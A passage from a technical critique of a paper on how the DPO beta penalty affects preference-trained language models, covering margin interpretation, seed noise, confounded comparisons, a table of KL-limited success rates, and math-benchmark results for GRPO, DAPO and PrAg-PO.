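Pollanen treats a higher beta as more "alignment pressure", which is the reverse of its role in the penalised objective. The margins could show which runs moved further, but the paper doesn't say whether they include the factor beta, as logged DPO margins usually do. If they do, the last column is the log-ratio gap in nats, and the low-beta runs moved much further than the high-beta ones, as expected under the standard reading. If they don't, the margin itself is the gap, and the run at 0.1 moved about six times as far as the run at 0.0005.

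The margins probably include beta, but the evidence is not conclusive. The last column would fall whether or not they do, because it divides margins that vary about sixfold by a beta that varies 200-fold. Pollanen describes the margin as the quantity that DPO optimises, which suggests that it includes beta. The optimiser, AdamW, also largely cancels beta's effect on the size of each step, so a low-beta run has no obvious reason to move less. However, a gap as large as 2,800 nats would normally come with badly damaged text, and the run at 0.0005 had the best formatting score.

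The narrow band of better logic scores is weak evidence too. Five runs at a beta of 0.006 that differed only in random seed had logic scores with a standard deviation of about 0.13. The positive scores in the band range from 0.04 to 0.16, so chance could account for much of the pattern. At a beta of 0.010, the score of 0.04 is the average of three questions that scored 2.38, −0.62 and −1.62. The sign of such an average depends heavily on which three questions the test includes.

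Pollanen also reports that the harm from a high beta persists after beta is lowered. Five Mistral runs at a beta of 0.01 had an average logic score of 0.29. Five others, trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01, averaged −0.12. However, the second group trained for twice as long, and the comparison includes no runs of 400 steps at 0.01, so longer training alone could explain the lower score. By the standard reading, lowering beta from 0.02 to 0.01 weakened the penalty and so increased the preference pressure.

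The main table has no scores for Mistral before DPO, so it does not show whether the model lost an ability or never gained it. The negation score, for instance, is lower at high betas. Training may have damaged the ability, or the stronger penalty may have blocked an improvement.

Some of Pollanen's advice for developers who sweep beta is still sound, such as repeating runs with different seeds, testing several abilities separately and not choosing a model by its preference margin. Llama 2 runs with higher margins had lower logic scores, with a correlation of −0.91 across the 13 betas.

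### When a strong penalty blocks new abilities

The less often the reference model succeeds at a task, the further a model must diverge from it to learn that task. If the reference solves a problem with probability p, the closest model that always solves it is the reference with its wrong answers removed, and the penalised divergence between the two is −ln p. The table gives this divergence and the best success rate the penalised objective allows when a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

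| Reference success rate | Distance to certain success (nats) | Beta 1 | Beta 0.3 | Beta 0.1 | Beta 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 23% | 76% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.7% | 22% | 99.6% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.3% | 2.7% | 96% | Almost 100% |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 0.0003% | 0.003% | 2.2% | 99.8% |

At a beta of 0.1, the penalty barely limits success on problems that the reference model solves once in a hundred attempts, but it prevents the trained model from reliably solving problems that the reference model solves once in a million. Real training runs can fall short of these limits because any change in the wording of a long solution adds to the penalty.

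This is consistent with the sweeps by Shah and colleagues, d'Aliberti and colleagues and the ARMOR team, in which high betas held back mathematics scores. Comparisons between published training methods are less informative. In *PrAg-PO*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) leave out the KL penalty and note that the developers of three earlier methods (DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO) had removed it because it might hold models too close to the reference. Lu and colleagues trained small models on 8,500 mathematics problems, varying the instructions and answer formats to keep the models from overfitting to one prompt. The table shows average scores on five sets of mathematics tests.

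| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 25.2 |
| GRPO | 42.6 | 48.7 |
| DAPO | 44.1 | 53.9 |
| PrAg-PO | 45.2 | 56.2 |

DAPO's advantage over GRPO cannot be attributed to removing the penalty alone, because DAPO also changes how training selects problems, limits updates and averages the loss. Dr. GRPO, which also removes the penalty, scored 42.1 on the Qwen2.5 model, slightly below GRPO. PrAg-PO's gain over DAPO cannot come from dropping the penalty, since neither method has one.
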